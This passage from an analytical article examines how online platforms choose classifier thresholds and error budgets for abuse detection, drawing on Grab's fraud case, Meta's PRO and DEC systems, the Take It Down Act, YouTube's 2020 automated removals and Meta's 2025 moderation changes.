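By their formula, capping the false positive rate at 5% requires at least 59 legitimate examples that were not used in training. Capping it at 0.02%, the rate at the example platform's strict threshold, requires about 15,000, and someone must have checked that they are all legitimate. Precision floors have a similar weakness. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) proves that if engineers choose the lowest threshold that seems to meet a precision target, the risk of missing the target grows with the number of thresholds they try.

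The floor and the cap may lead to the same threshold today but very different ones after a wave of abuse. Suppose the base rate on the example platform rises from 1% to 4%, and the platform can choose only between its strict and loose thresholds.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision floor of 85%** | strict | loose |
| Legitimate accounts restricted | 19,800 | 480,000 |
| Abusive accounts missed | 400,000 | 400,000 |
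| **False positive cap of 0.1%** | strict | strict |
| Legitimate accounts restricted | 19,800 | 19,200 |
| Abusive accounts missed | 400,000 | 1,600,000 |

More abuse doesn't change the false positive rate at a given threshold, so a platform that caps that rate keeps its threshold where it was. But more abuse raises the loose threshold's precision from 64.5% to 88%, which is above the precision floor, so a platform that relies on that floor can switch to the loose threshold. A legitimate user then becomes 25 times as likely to be restricted, although her behaviour hasn't changed.

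That can be reasonable. At a base rate of 4%, moving to the loose threshold catches 1.2 million more abusers and restricts 460,800 more legitimate users, so the basic rule also leads to the loose threshold if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) includes a removal rule designed to do this by lowering its threshold when harm on the platform rises above a reference level. The cap suits a platform that wants to promise each honest user a small, fixed risk whatever the spammers do, but here it misses 1.2 million abusers that the loose threshold would catch.

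*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that limiting one type of error leaves the other free to grow, so it lets the classifier decline to decide some cases. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to hateful posts, capping the share of hateful posts allowed at 5% and the share of harmless posts flagged at 10%. Posts that score between two thresholds go to human reviewers, and the system picks the pair of thresholds that meets both caps with the least work for reviewers.

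### Average and marginal precision

Another flaw of a precision floor is that it sets a minimum for the average over all restricted accounts, but changing the threshold affects only the accounts near it.

Suppose a platform restricts 1,000 accounts. A clumsy script runs 900 of them, all abusive. The other 100 scored just above the threshold, and half of them belong to legitimate users. Overall precision is 95%, but precision among those 100 is only 50%. If a wrongful restriction is even slightly worse than a missed abuser, the platform should have left those 100 alone. The figure to compare with C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) is therefore the marginal precision, which is the share of abusers among the accounts that a slightly lower threshold would add.

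*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) provides real figures for calculating a threshold. He and Loh work at Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia. In 2025, fraudsters there registered accounts in bulk, paid for fictitious trips with promotional codes, and shared the proceeds with colluding drivers. Paying with a promotional code is weak evidence of fraud because many honest customers do it, and by itself this signal had a precision of about 16%. But thousands of fake accounts had to cash out through a few hundred drivers. The system therefore scores each driver by how far their share of promotional trips exceeds the platform's average, adjusted for the number of trips. If a driver's score passes the threshold, the system flags the associated passengers.

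The first four columns below come from one day at the peak of the attack. The last column shows what each lower threshold adds to the one above it.

| Threshold | Accounts flagged | Precision | Recall | Fraudsters among the added accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,196 | 93.7% | 89.9% | – |
| 10 | 3,650 | 91.0% | 99.7% | 328 of 454 (72%) |
| 5 | 3,843 | 86.6% | 99.9% | 7 of 193 (4%) |
| 1 | 3,956 | 84.2% | 99.9% | 0 of 113 (0%) |

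Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 increases precision by less than three points and loses a tenth of the fraudsters. Lowering it from 10 to 5 leaves overall precision at nearly 87%, but 186 of the 193 added accounts were not known fraudsters. That step is worthwhile only if missing a fraudster is about 27 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. A platform that required at least 84% precision would lower the threshold to 1, flagging another 113 people without catching any more fraudsters.

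He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40 because scores in quiet periods never rose above about 30, though they accept that an operator who cares more about recall may prefer 10. Compared with 10, a threshold of 40 avoids 126 wrongful flags but misses 328 more fraudsters, so it is better only if a wrongful flag does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a missed fraudster. At Grab, a flag leads to human review rather than an automatic ban, so a wrongful flag does fairly little harm, which favours 10.

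The curve comes from one day of one attack. Recall here counts only fraudsters who used a promotional code, though nearly all did. Accounts were counted as fraudsters only if staff blocked them after a manual review, so some of the 186 may be fraudsters the reviewers missed. In a second incident with stolen credit cards, the threshold hardly mattered, and every setting caught the same 81 known fraudsters.

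### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs both costs in one unit. Elkan notes that the unit need not be money and could be wasted time or the severity of an illness, but every cost has to be measured from the same starting point. Often there is no natural unit. A wrongly banned student may lose touch with her new classmates, and a wrongly banned shopkeeper may lose a month's income. A missed spammer wastes a few seconds for each of several thousand people, and a missed fraudster may take someone's savings. Wilson and colleagues assign a weight to each kind of harm, and these weights "implicitly convert all metrics into a common unit". In their example, blocking one legitimate post is as bad as allowing w spam posts. Any system that acts on both harms implies some value of w, but the mathematics doesn't determine what that value should be.

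A single threshold also assumes that all mistakes of the same kind are equally harmful. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount. With Elkan's other illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud reaches 23%, but a $1,000 payment at just under 4%. By the same logic, a platform should be more certain before banning an account that someone depends on than before banning one opened an hour ago.

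Finally, whoever sets the threshold may not be the one harmed by the mistakes. In the table of spam-filter ratios, ignoring the sender's trouble in re-sending a blocked message lowers the ratio from 9 to 1 and the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. The filter then blocks more real mail because the inconvenience falls on someone else. The business costs that Wilson and colleagues list all fall on the company: staff to handle appeals, users who leave, lower engagement and computer hardware. These costs reflect a banned user's loss only so far as it makes that user less active or gives the staff more work.

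Conversely, a platform that overlooks the victims of missed abuse will set the threshold too high. Horwitz (2025), reporting for Reuters on internal Meta documents, found that the company banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and charged suspects below that level higher advertising rates. If the scores are calibrated, a 95% threshold implies that wrongly banning one advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones running. Meta may have had several reasons for choosing 95%, and its spokesman said that the documents "present a selective view". But Meta loses revenue when it bans any advertiser, honest or not, while most of the loss from a scam falls on the people it deceives. Counting their losses in full might reduce the ratio from 19 to 3, which would lower the threshold to 75%.

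## How do platforms decide how many mistakes to allow?

Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Facebook, write in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* that companies can put a price on a wrongful restriction or a missed case of abuse only in narrow settings such as online purchases. A platform can instead set an error budget, the total harm to legitimate users that it allows its anti-abuse system to cause, and stop as much abuse as it can within that limit.

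Wilson and colleagues describe Predictive Response Optimization (PRO), a system Meta used to decide what to do about Instagram and Facebook accounts that seemed to be scraping, which means copying other users' data with automated tools. They argue that the real goal of people who fight abuse, beyond detecting it, was always to choose responses that leave as little abuse as possible while keeping the drawbacks acceptable to the company.

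### The budget and the weight

Written as mathematics, the problem is to choose an action for every account so as to

minimise total abuse, subject to total cost ≤ B

where B is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. In the example that Wilson and colleagues use, abuse is the number of spam posts and cost is the number of genuine posts blocked, including those that a disabled user would have written. "The business" sets B.

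A platform can't solve this problem afresh each time an account does something suspicious, because every restriction uses up some of the budget for all the others. So PRO replaces the budget with a price. For each account, it picks the action with the lowest value of

expected spam posts + w × expected genuine posts blocked

where w is the number of spam posts that count as much as one blocked genuine post. Suppose the models make these predictions for the coming week, averaged over all accounts with the same signals as the student's, most of which belong to spammers.

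| Action | Spam posts | Genuine posts blocked | Total at w = 5 | Total at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Show a CAPTCHA | 10 | 0.2 | 11 | 12 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a weight of 5 the platform disables the student's account, and at 10 it asks her to solve a CAPTCHA instead, with the switch at about 7.7. Without the CAPTCHA option, it would disable her account at either weight, since 15 is still far below 40. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect more from adding actions than from tuning a threshold, because a middle option can spare honest users while still stopping most of the spam.

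PRO never classifies the student as a spammer or a legitimate user. Wilson and colleagues note that the terms "false positive" and "false negative" don't strictly apply to it. They use "over-enforcement" for an action that turns out to have harmed a user too much, though the distinction makes no practical difference to a student who has lost her account.

### Setting the weight each day

A separate model predicts each measure for each action, so two measures and three actions need six models. Engineers train each model on accounts that have already received the corresponding action. To keep learning, PRO adds some randomness to the predictions before comparing them, so it occasionally chooses an action that didn't have the best predicted result.

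This experimenting has a downside for users. On Facebook, the team added a new action that logged an account out everywhere and then allowed it only one session at a time. PRO's choices took about a month to settle, and until then the test group had more automated requests and less genuine-looking activity. But a system that stopped experimenting would soon be out of date. On Instagram, a warning that suspected scrapers had to acknowledge cut scraping by 15% in its first trial, and PRO chose it 13% of the time. A month later, some scrapers had learned to get past the warning, and PRO chose it only 4% of the time.

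A second program, the controller, sets the weights. It takes a random sample of the previous day's accounts, tries many sets of weights close to the current ones, and predicts how much abuse each set would have allowed and how much of each budget it would have used. It then adopts the set with the least predicted abuse that stays within every budget.

Managers at Meta set a budget for the total restrictions on honest users, and that budget determines the weight w, so nobody has to decide how many spam posts one honest post is worth. Economists would call w a shadow price because it measures how much more abuse the platform could stop if the budget were slightly larger. If a wave of spam makes more accounts look suspicious, restrictions on honest users could exceed the budget, so the controller raises w to limit them.

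When the system does not use its whole cost budget, Wilson and colleagues describe it as "too lenient," and the controller lowers w. The budget is therefore closer to a target than to a ceiling. In a quiet week, PRO can restrict more borderline accounts simply because some of the budget is left, provided that this removes at least a little more abuse.

### Two experiments with very different results

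In 2023 the team tested PRO against the existing hand-written rules on Instagram and Facebook. An account entered the test if any of the network's automation classifiers scored it above that classifier's threshold for 90% precision. The team then randomly assigned each account to the old rules or to PRO, which made two groups of about half a million accounts on each network.

The abuse measure counted scraping requests, weighted by how much personal information each one obtained. Two other measures tracked unwanted effects: the number of days an account was active, and the number of days its user filed a bug report. These are averages over 14 days.

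| | Instagram, old rules | Instagram, PRO | Facebook, old rules | Facebook, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scraping requests per account | 16,700 | 6,830 | 3,540 | 3,380 |
| Days active per account | 2.94 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Days with a bug report, per 1,000 accounts | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

Scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook. Neither measure of side effects got significantly worse on either network, though the 12% rise in bug reports on Instagram came fairly close to significance (p = 0.09).

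The old rules explain most of the gap. Instagram's rule disabled an account if its automation score passed a fixed level, and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rule disabled a suspected account only if it also had a high general abuse score, was newly registered, or had recently gone through the process for recovering a hijacked account. Other suspected accounts were sent through that recovery process instead. PRO therefore had much less to improve on at Facebook. The team had also copied the system over from Instagram without tuning it as thoroughly.

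PRO's wider choice of responses on Instagram probably mattered too, although Wilson and colleagues don't list it among their reasons. There, PRO could also use a warning, a code sent by text message or a CAPTCHA, none of which it had on Facebook. If these middle options are as valuable as the researchers argue, they should have helped Instagram. For a platform that already has decent rules, the 4.5% looks like the better guide to what a system of this kind would add at first.

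### What "no harm to users" measured

The finding of no harm may not hold for legitimate accounts, because the days-active figure is an average over all the accounts in the experiment, most of which were abusive. At the classifiers' precision of about 90%, the two experiments would have included roughly 208,000 legitimate accounts. Suppose a tenth of the Instagram accounts were legitimate and PRO cut their activity from 4 days to 3. The overall average would still have risen from 2.94 to 2.98 if the abusive accounts had stayed active for 0.16 of a day longer. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published averages can't rule it out.

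Bug reports were too rare for PRO to predict, though they could have helped protect honest users, who have more reason to complain. Wilson and colleagues measure each model's error on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The bug-report models scored 1.13 on Instagram and 0.99 on Facebook, so they were no use for predicting which users an action would upset. The models for days active did much better, at 0.24 and 0.33. In practice, PRO's protection for honest users depended almost entirely on whether they kept using the app.

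An average can also hide harm to a small group. In June 2023 the team saw signs that PRO was too harsh on people who used Instagram through a phone's web browser. They began measuring harm to this group separately, using days active on the mobile web, and gave that measure its own budget. Between the week before the change and a week just after it, days active on the mobile web rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%. The paper's introduction describes this as a 68% fall in churn, meaning users who leave, but the team measured the rise in active days. They had no control group, because they judged the harm serious enough to fix at once, so something else may have contributed. The overall measure of days active was already in place but hadn't prevented the problem, presumably because the mobile web is a small part of Instagram.

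The team knew of another such group, "power users", but had not yet protected it. Power users are honest people who use the site so heavily that they look automated. Wilson and colleagues write that they are too few for wrongful restrictions on them to affect the global cost measures. The controller's measurements would therefore barely change if PRO restricted every one of them. To fix this, Wilson and colleagues suggest new measures or new actions.

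Other losses don't appear in the measures. If PRO locks a baker out of the Instagram account through which she takes her orders, it records a few lost days of activity, as it would for someone who only browses. It records no loss for her customers, because the models cover only an action's effect on the account that receives it. If she depends on the account so much that she returns as soon as it reopens, the recorded loss may be smaller for her than for a casual user who gives up.

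### Precision targets at Facebook

Many systems have no daily controller, so their engineers choose a level of precision instead. One example is Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC), which uses data about an account's neighbours in the network. In their paper on DEC, Xu and colleagues call 95% precision a common point for comparing systems.

| | Precision | Recall | Abusive accounts caught for each legitimate one |
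|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the PRO experiments | 90% | – | 9 |
| DEC, accounts that earlier defences had missed | 95% | 50% | 19 |
| DEC, all accounts | 95% | 98.1% | 19 |
| DEC, all accounts | 99% | 95.5% | 99 |
| DEC in live use, lowest figure in a month | 97% | – | 32 |

The 50% recall applies only to the hardest cases, accounts that had already got past Facebook's other systems. On a random sample of all accounts, DEC found nearly all the abusive ones at the same precision. Recall depends heavily on what other systems have already removed, so comparing two platforms' recall figures can easily mislead.

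On those hardest cases, an older kind of classifier that looked only at an account's own behaviour never reached 95% precision, however few accounts it flagged, so a firm 95% target would have ruled it out.

Across all accounts, raising the precision target from 95% to 99% spares 42 legitimate users and misses 26 more abusers for every 1,000 abusive accounts. The stricter target is worthwhile unless missing an abuser is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly restricting a legitimate user. The sample had only 16,000 accounts, though, so the difference may come from a few dozen people.

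Kozlov and colleagues estimate that even if 99% of flags were correct, a platform with billions of users would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day. Facebook acted against 1.1 billion accounts as fake in the last quarter of 2025. If 1% of those were mistakes, that would be about 120,000 a day. Kozlov and colleagues conclude that the response to a flag must be something an honest user can get past, such as a phone check.

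### Severity

The more harm a missed abuser does, the more mistakes a platform will accept to catch one. Levy and Robinson give the example of a new account that contacts many people who appear to be children, most of whom turn it down. It could be spam, or it could be the start of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The platform doesn't need to know which, because closing the account quickly may prevent the harm either way. But a girl who has just changed schools and is adding everyone in her new year group might look much the same, and the platform could close her account by mistake.

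A flag that is good enough for closing an account can be much too weak for reporting its owner to the police. Levy and Robinson argue that a tip based only on an account's behaviour, with no content to support it, would almost certainly fall short of what surveillance or an arrest requires. The severity of the suspected abuse is a reason both to act and to be cautious, because the worst abuse also has the worst consequences for a person wrongly suspected of it.

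### Staff and other costs

Reviewers are expensive. According to Xu and colleagues, reviewers at Facebook look at hundreds of signals to label an account as abusive or legitimate. During their evaluation, the company labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day just to estimate how much abuse remained. A cautious process also creates work for the agencies that receive its reports, as in child protection. The UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house for online child abuse in 2021, and passed 20,038 of them to local police. Levy and Robinson explain that some of the rest were incomplete or turned out not to concern child abuse.

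The first cost on Wilson and colleagues' list is the size of the team that handles appeals, which is an odd measure of harm because it depends on how many users appeal. A team that can handle 5,000 appeals a day from wrongly restricted users can cope with 10,000 wrongful restrictions a day if half of those users appeal, and 50,000 if only one in ten does. By this measure, hiding the appeal form would seem to give a platform room for more mistakes.

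Cost can also affect which response a user gets. Meta pays for every text message that carries a verification code, so the team added the cost of messages to PRO's measures on Instagram. PRO then reserved codes for the accounts on which they worked best and used other actions for the rest. In an experiment with more than a million accounts in each group, spending on messages fell by 80% with no significant change in scraping. Wilson and colleagues do not report whether honest users found the other actions easier or harder than the codes.

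Executives can also change how many mistakes a platform allows overall. Meta's did so in January 2025, when they announced that the company would require more confidence before removing some kinds of post.

### Advertising and subscriptions

How a platform earns its money may affect how many errors it wants to avoid. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang explore this in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, using a theoretical model of a single platform that removes posts, not accounts.

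Each user in the model has a position between 0 (mild) and 1 (extreme). Everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own, and extreme users enjoy posting most. The platform tries to remove every post above a cut-off it chooses, but its technology makes mistakes. It removes a post above the cut-off with probability ½ + k and one below it with probability ½ − k. At k = 0.4, for example, it removes 90% of the posts it means to remove and 10% of the others. At k = ½ it makes no mistakes. A user whose post is removed suffers a loss, c.

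A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible. Imperfect technology helps it keep extreme users, because some of their posts survive, but drives away some mild users, whose posts it removes by mistake. If few mild users leave, the platform can end up with more users than perfect technology would give it, and may then prefer the worse technology even if the better one is free. If too many mild users leave, the platform prefers the more accurate technology.

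In this model, a platform funded by subscriptions always prefers perfect technology, because it can charge more for a better service. An imaginary planner who cares only about users' welfare does too. A platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but it sets a looser standard when it does. The planner's standard lies between the two.

These results are theoretical, and Liu and colleagues present their prediction that subscription platforms will have the better technology as a hypothesis for others to test. Their model also leaves out advertisers who refuse to appear beside offensive posts. Such advertisers would push a platform to remove more, and in other work that Liu and colleagues cite, they are the only reason platforms moderate.

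The role of c is the part of the model most relevant to wrongful restrictions. In the model, an advertising platform cares about its mistakes only to the extent that they make people leave. PRO mainly measures the harm from mistakes by days active, which works in much the same way.

### Laws that punish one kind of error

In the United States, the law mostly leaves this decision to platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post. It also protects them when they remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, even if it is lawful. Platforms therefore face fairly little legal risk whether they remove too much or too little, so commercial costs largely determine the threshold.

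A law that punishes platforms only for missing bad posts gives them a reason to accept more false positives, because the harm of removing a good post falls on its author. Legal scholars call it "collateral censorship" when a company removes other people's lawful speech to protect itself from liability.

The clearest current example is the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. President Trump signed it in May 2025. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, platforms had until 19 May 2026 to give people a way to request removal. They must remove the image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The agency has also written to 12 "nudify" sites, which make fake nude pictures of real people, demanding that they comply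 and threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply*, 2026). It was still inviting complaints in late September (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Removing lawful material by mistake carries no such penalty. According to the National Law Review, the Act's safe harbour protects a platform that takes down reported material even if the material turns out to be lawful.

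Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $50 in staff time and lost goodwill, and leaving up an image it should have removed costs the full $53,088. Under the basic threshold formula, the platform should remove any reported image with at least a 0.1% chance of being covered by the Act. This exaggerates the pressure, because the agency won't discover and penalise every failure. If it penalised one in a hundred, the expected cost would be $531 and the threshold would be about 9%. In either case, a platform that considered only its own costs would remove most of the images it thought were probably lawful.

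A low threshold may still be right for these images. If leaving one up does 50 times as much harm as removing a lawful picture, the formula gives a threshold of 2%. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, reports that the Act passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without objection, and that more than 100 organisations endorsed it, including Microsoft. It also notes that many states had no protection against images made with AI.

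Critics object mainly to the removal process. The digital rights group EFF argues that it threatens free expression and due process and applies to too broad a category of content. Greeno (2025) argues in the law journal article *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* that the Act conflicts with the purposes of Section 230 and risks discouraging lawful speech, but would keep it with a few changes. The formula shows a narrower problem. The Act penalizes a platform for ignoring a valid request but not for complying with a false one, so the platform gains little by checking whether a request is honest, and it has only two days to do so.

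Through its website, the agency collects complaints about platforms that leave images up or offer no way to request removal. Those complaints don't measure how many lawful pictures platforms have taken down. The Act has no provision on banning the person who posted an image, but if a platform counts each removal as a strike, wrongful removals could lead it to ban a user.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives platforms some reason to avoid wrongful restrictions. It requires them to explain restrictions and report errors, which makes a wrongful restriction a little more expensive for them.

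### Who sets the budget and who pays

The platforms have a reasonable case. They can't avoid every error, and an explicit budget at least takes honest users' losses into account. Wilson and colleagues stress that abuse harms users too, and that their system exists to balance the two harms. A company that restricts too many honest people also loses activity, and PRO can respond to that loss faster than a committee would. When a bug in Instagram's check of users' face photos left some people unable to finish it, PRO automatically stopped using the check within two days.

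Critics reply that the company chooses the budget, decides what counts as a harm, and doesn't bear the consequences of most errors. The users in the PRO experiments didn't know they were taking part. Wilson and colleagues say that asking for consent would have been a large engineering task and might have biased the results, and that the company's reviewers considered the terms of service sufficient.

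The mobile-web case partly supports both sides. Meta noticed the problem and acted quickly, but PRO had been harming mobile-web users while apparently staying within its budget, and the harm stopped only after someone decided to count those users separately.

That case also suggests that a platform can count more people without tolerating more abuse. In theory, if a system is already making the best use of its budget, an extra constraint can only increase abuse or leave it unchanged. Scraping fell by 12% when the team added one, so PRO had probably been making poor decisions about mobile-web users, and some of the harm to them had protected no one.

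## What happens when the threshold moves or the classifier improves?

A platform can change how many legitimate users it restricts by moving its threshold or improving its classifier. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. For the example platform of 100 million accounts, the table includes a hypothetical new classifier that can also run at a strict or a loose threshold.

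| | Recall | False positive rate | Legitimate accounts restricted | Abusive accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, strict | 60% | 0.02% | 19,800 | 400,000 |
| Old classifier, loose | 90% | 0.5% | 495,000 | 100,000 |
| New classifier, strict | 70% | 0.01% | 9,900 | 300,000 |
| New classifier, loose | 90% | 0.1% | 99,000 | 100,000 |

With the old classifier, sparing 475,200 legitimate users meant missing 300,000 more abusers. If the platform keeps the loose setting and installs the new classifier, it spares 396,000 legitimate users without missing more abusers.

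Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a platform raised its threshold or improved its classifier, because either change lets the platform truthfully say that it wrongly restricts far fewer accounts. The only way to distinguish them is by how much abuse the platform misses, which is hard to measure. Platforms also tend to change thresholds, classifiers and rules within the same few months.

### YouTube removes more, 2020

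YouTube's software normally flags videos, and people then decide whether they break the rules. In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many of those reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let the software remove videos without review, knowing that some would be innocent. YouTube chose the second option and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

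Losing reviewers worsened the trade-off, so both options were worse than the system YouTube had before. The company chose the one with more wrongful removals.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube said this was more than double the previous quarter's total. The other figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

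| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against video removals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Channels removed | about 2 million | about 2 million |

The doubling probably overstates the policy's effect, because removals were low in the first quarter. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for the second quarter of 2019, so removals rose only 27% over the year. They rose most steeply where YouTube had knowingly accepted lower accuracy. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism went from about 260,000 to 921,000.

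After appeals, YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, which were half of the removals that users appealed and 1.4% of all removals that quarter. If YouTube was right to reinstate them, at least 1.4% of the removals were mistakes. The reversal rate for appeals can't be applied to all removals, because users appealed fewer than 3% of them, and people who believe they broke no rule are more likely to appeal than people who posted a scam.

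The change from one quarter to the next is more informative. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000, so about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. If YouTube removed half as many videos in the first quarter as in the second, it reversed about 0.7% of the first quarter's removals but 2.1% of the additional 5.7 million. The extra removals were therefore about three times as likely to end in a reversal, as one would expect of videos closer to the threshold. (This assumes that the removals YouTube would have made anyway led to appeals and reversals at the old rate.)

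The true number of wrongful removals was probably well above 161,000. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software in a normal quarter. If the software removed even one million such videos while reviewers were away, that would be six times the number reinstated. YouTube may have required a higher score for removal without review, so the software could have removed fewer of them.

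Creators also had less reason than usual to appeal, because YouTube decided not to give strikes for videos that no person had reviewed unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. This kept wrongly removed videos from adding up to wrongful bans. YouTube had relaxed its standard for removing videos with little change to its standard for punishing accounts, which may be why the number of channels removed stayed flat while video removals doubled.

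What the policy achieved is harder to determine. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Neal Mohan, YouTube's product chief, presented this as evidence of the power of AI. Fast removal limits the harm from a bad video, but an innocent video removed within minutes also has no views, so the figures don't distinguish correct removals from mistakes. By September YouTube was planning to bring back more human review.

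### Meta removes less, 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less severe violations, the company would mostly wait for a user report before acting.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes changes to both thresholds and classifiers. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. It raised thresholds and switched off the most error-prone systems, which reduces mistaken removals but lets more violations through. It also gave classifiers additional signals and sometimes required several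 layers of review. These changes could reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, though extra review costs money and takes time.

Meta says its mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated that figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the fall at more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

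The explanation matters because a platform that removes less will make fewer mistaken removals even if its decisions are no more accurate, and Facebook did remove much less. The table combines Engadget's figures with a full-year comparison from eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

| Removals on Facebook | First quarter 2024 | Last quarter 2024 | First quarter 2025 |
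|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 436 million | 730 million | 366 million |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | – | 5.1 million |
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | – | 3.4 million |

Spam removals halved in one quarter but fell by only 16% over the year, so much of the quarterly drop may just reflect heavy spamming in late 2024. The figures for fake accounts are even more ambiguous. Facebook removed 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and 1 billion in the next, but that was still more than in the same quarter a year earlier. The 54% fall in removals for hateful conduct is harder to put down to chance, and it left them at their lowest level since 2018.

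A rough calculation suggests that the 75% fall in mistakes came partly from removing less. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. Suppose that share fell from 15%, the middle of Meta's estimate for December 2024, to about 10%, close to the worldwide figure in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If removals had stayed the same, mistakes would have fallen by only a third. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would also have to fall by more than 60%. The calculation is inexact because it mixes American and worldwide figures and treats spam inconsistently, but it agrees with Social Media Today's argument that the fall in mistakes partly reflected weaker enforcement.

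### Did more abuse get through?

Meta measures missed abuse by prevalence, which uses samples labeled by reviewers to estimate how often people see content that breaks the rules. Meta says prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation through 2025 and the first half of 2026. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
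|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second of 2025 | increased | changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling |
| Last of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection technology |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

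Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, from 6 or 7 views in every 10,000 to about 20. Meta attributes the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to make fewer mistakes, so there is no dispute that the higher thresholds caused at least some of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of 2025 to adjusted detection, which also suggests that the system's settings affect prevalence.

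But subtracting the 2024 figure from the 2026 figure does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the way prevalence is measured may also have changed. If reviewers began labelling more strictly in the third quarter of 2025, they would have counted posts that they used to pass. Reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose this way in the second quarter, although according to Meta people were not actually seeing more of it. Meta also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports, so the 2026 figures may depend on yet another method.

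Changes to the rules can also alter measured prevalence. Meta rewrote its policy on hateful conduct at the same time, and Engadget notes that the new version allows some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. If a post no longer breaks the rules, it doesn't add to prevalence when it stays up, and removing it no longer counts as correct. In AFP's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), a Meta spokesman said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. That may well be true under the new definition, but people could still have seen more of what the old rules prohibited.

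The main outside check comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse. It analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600.

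These increases are large, but the study had no comparison group. A new president took office in the same month as the policy change, and political anger could have risen anyway. Outsiders also can't easily count comments that Facebook has already deleted. If people wrote the same number of threats but Facebook deleted fewer of them, more would remain visible. Politicians would then see more abuse, even though people were not writing more threats.

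The study doesn't contradict Meta's claim that prevalence was mostly stable. A few thousand more threats hardly affect an average over everything people see on Facebook, much as wrongful restrictions on a few power users hardly affected the averages in Meta's PRO system.

404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* reports that three campaign groups surveyed 7,000 users from groups the policy is meant to protect, and most said they felt less safe. The survey is evidence of how the change felt to these users, but it didn't measure how much abuse got through.

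### What deletion does to a borderline commenter

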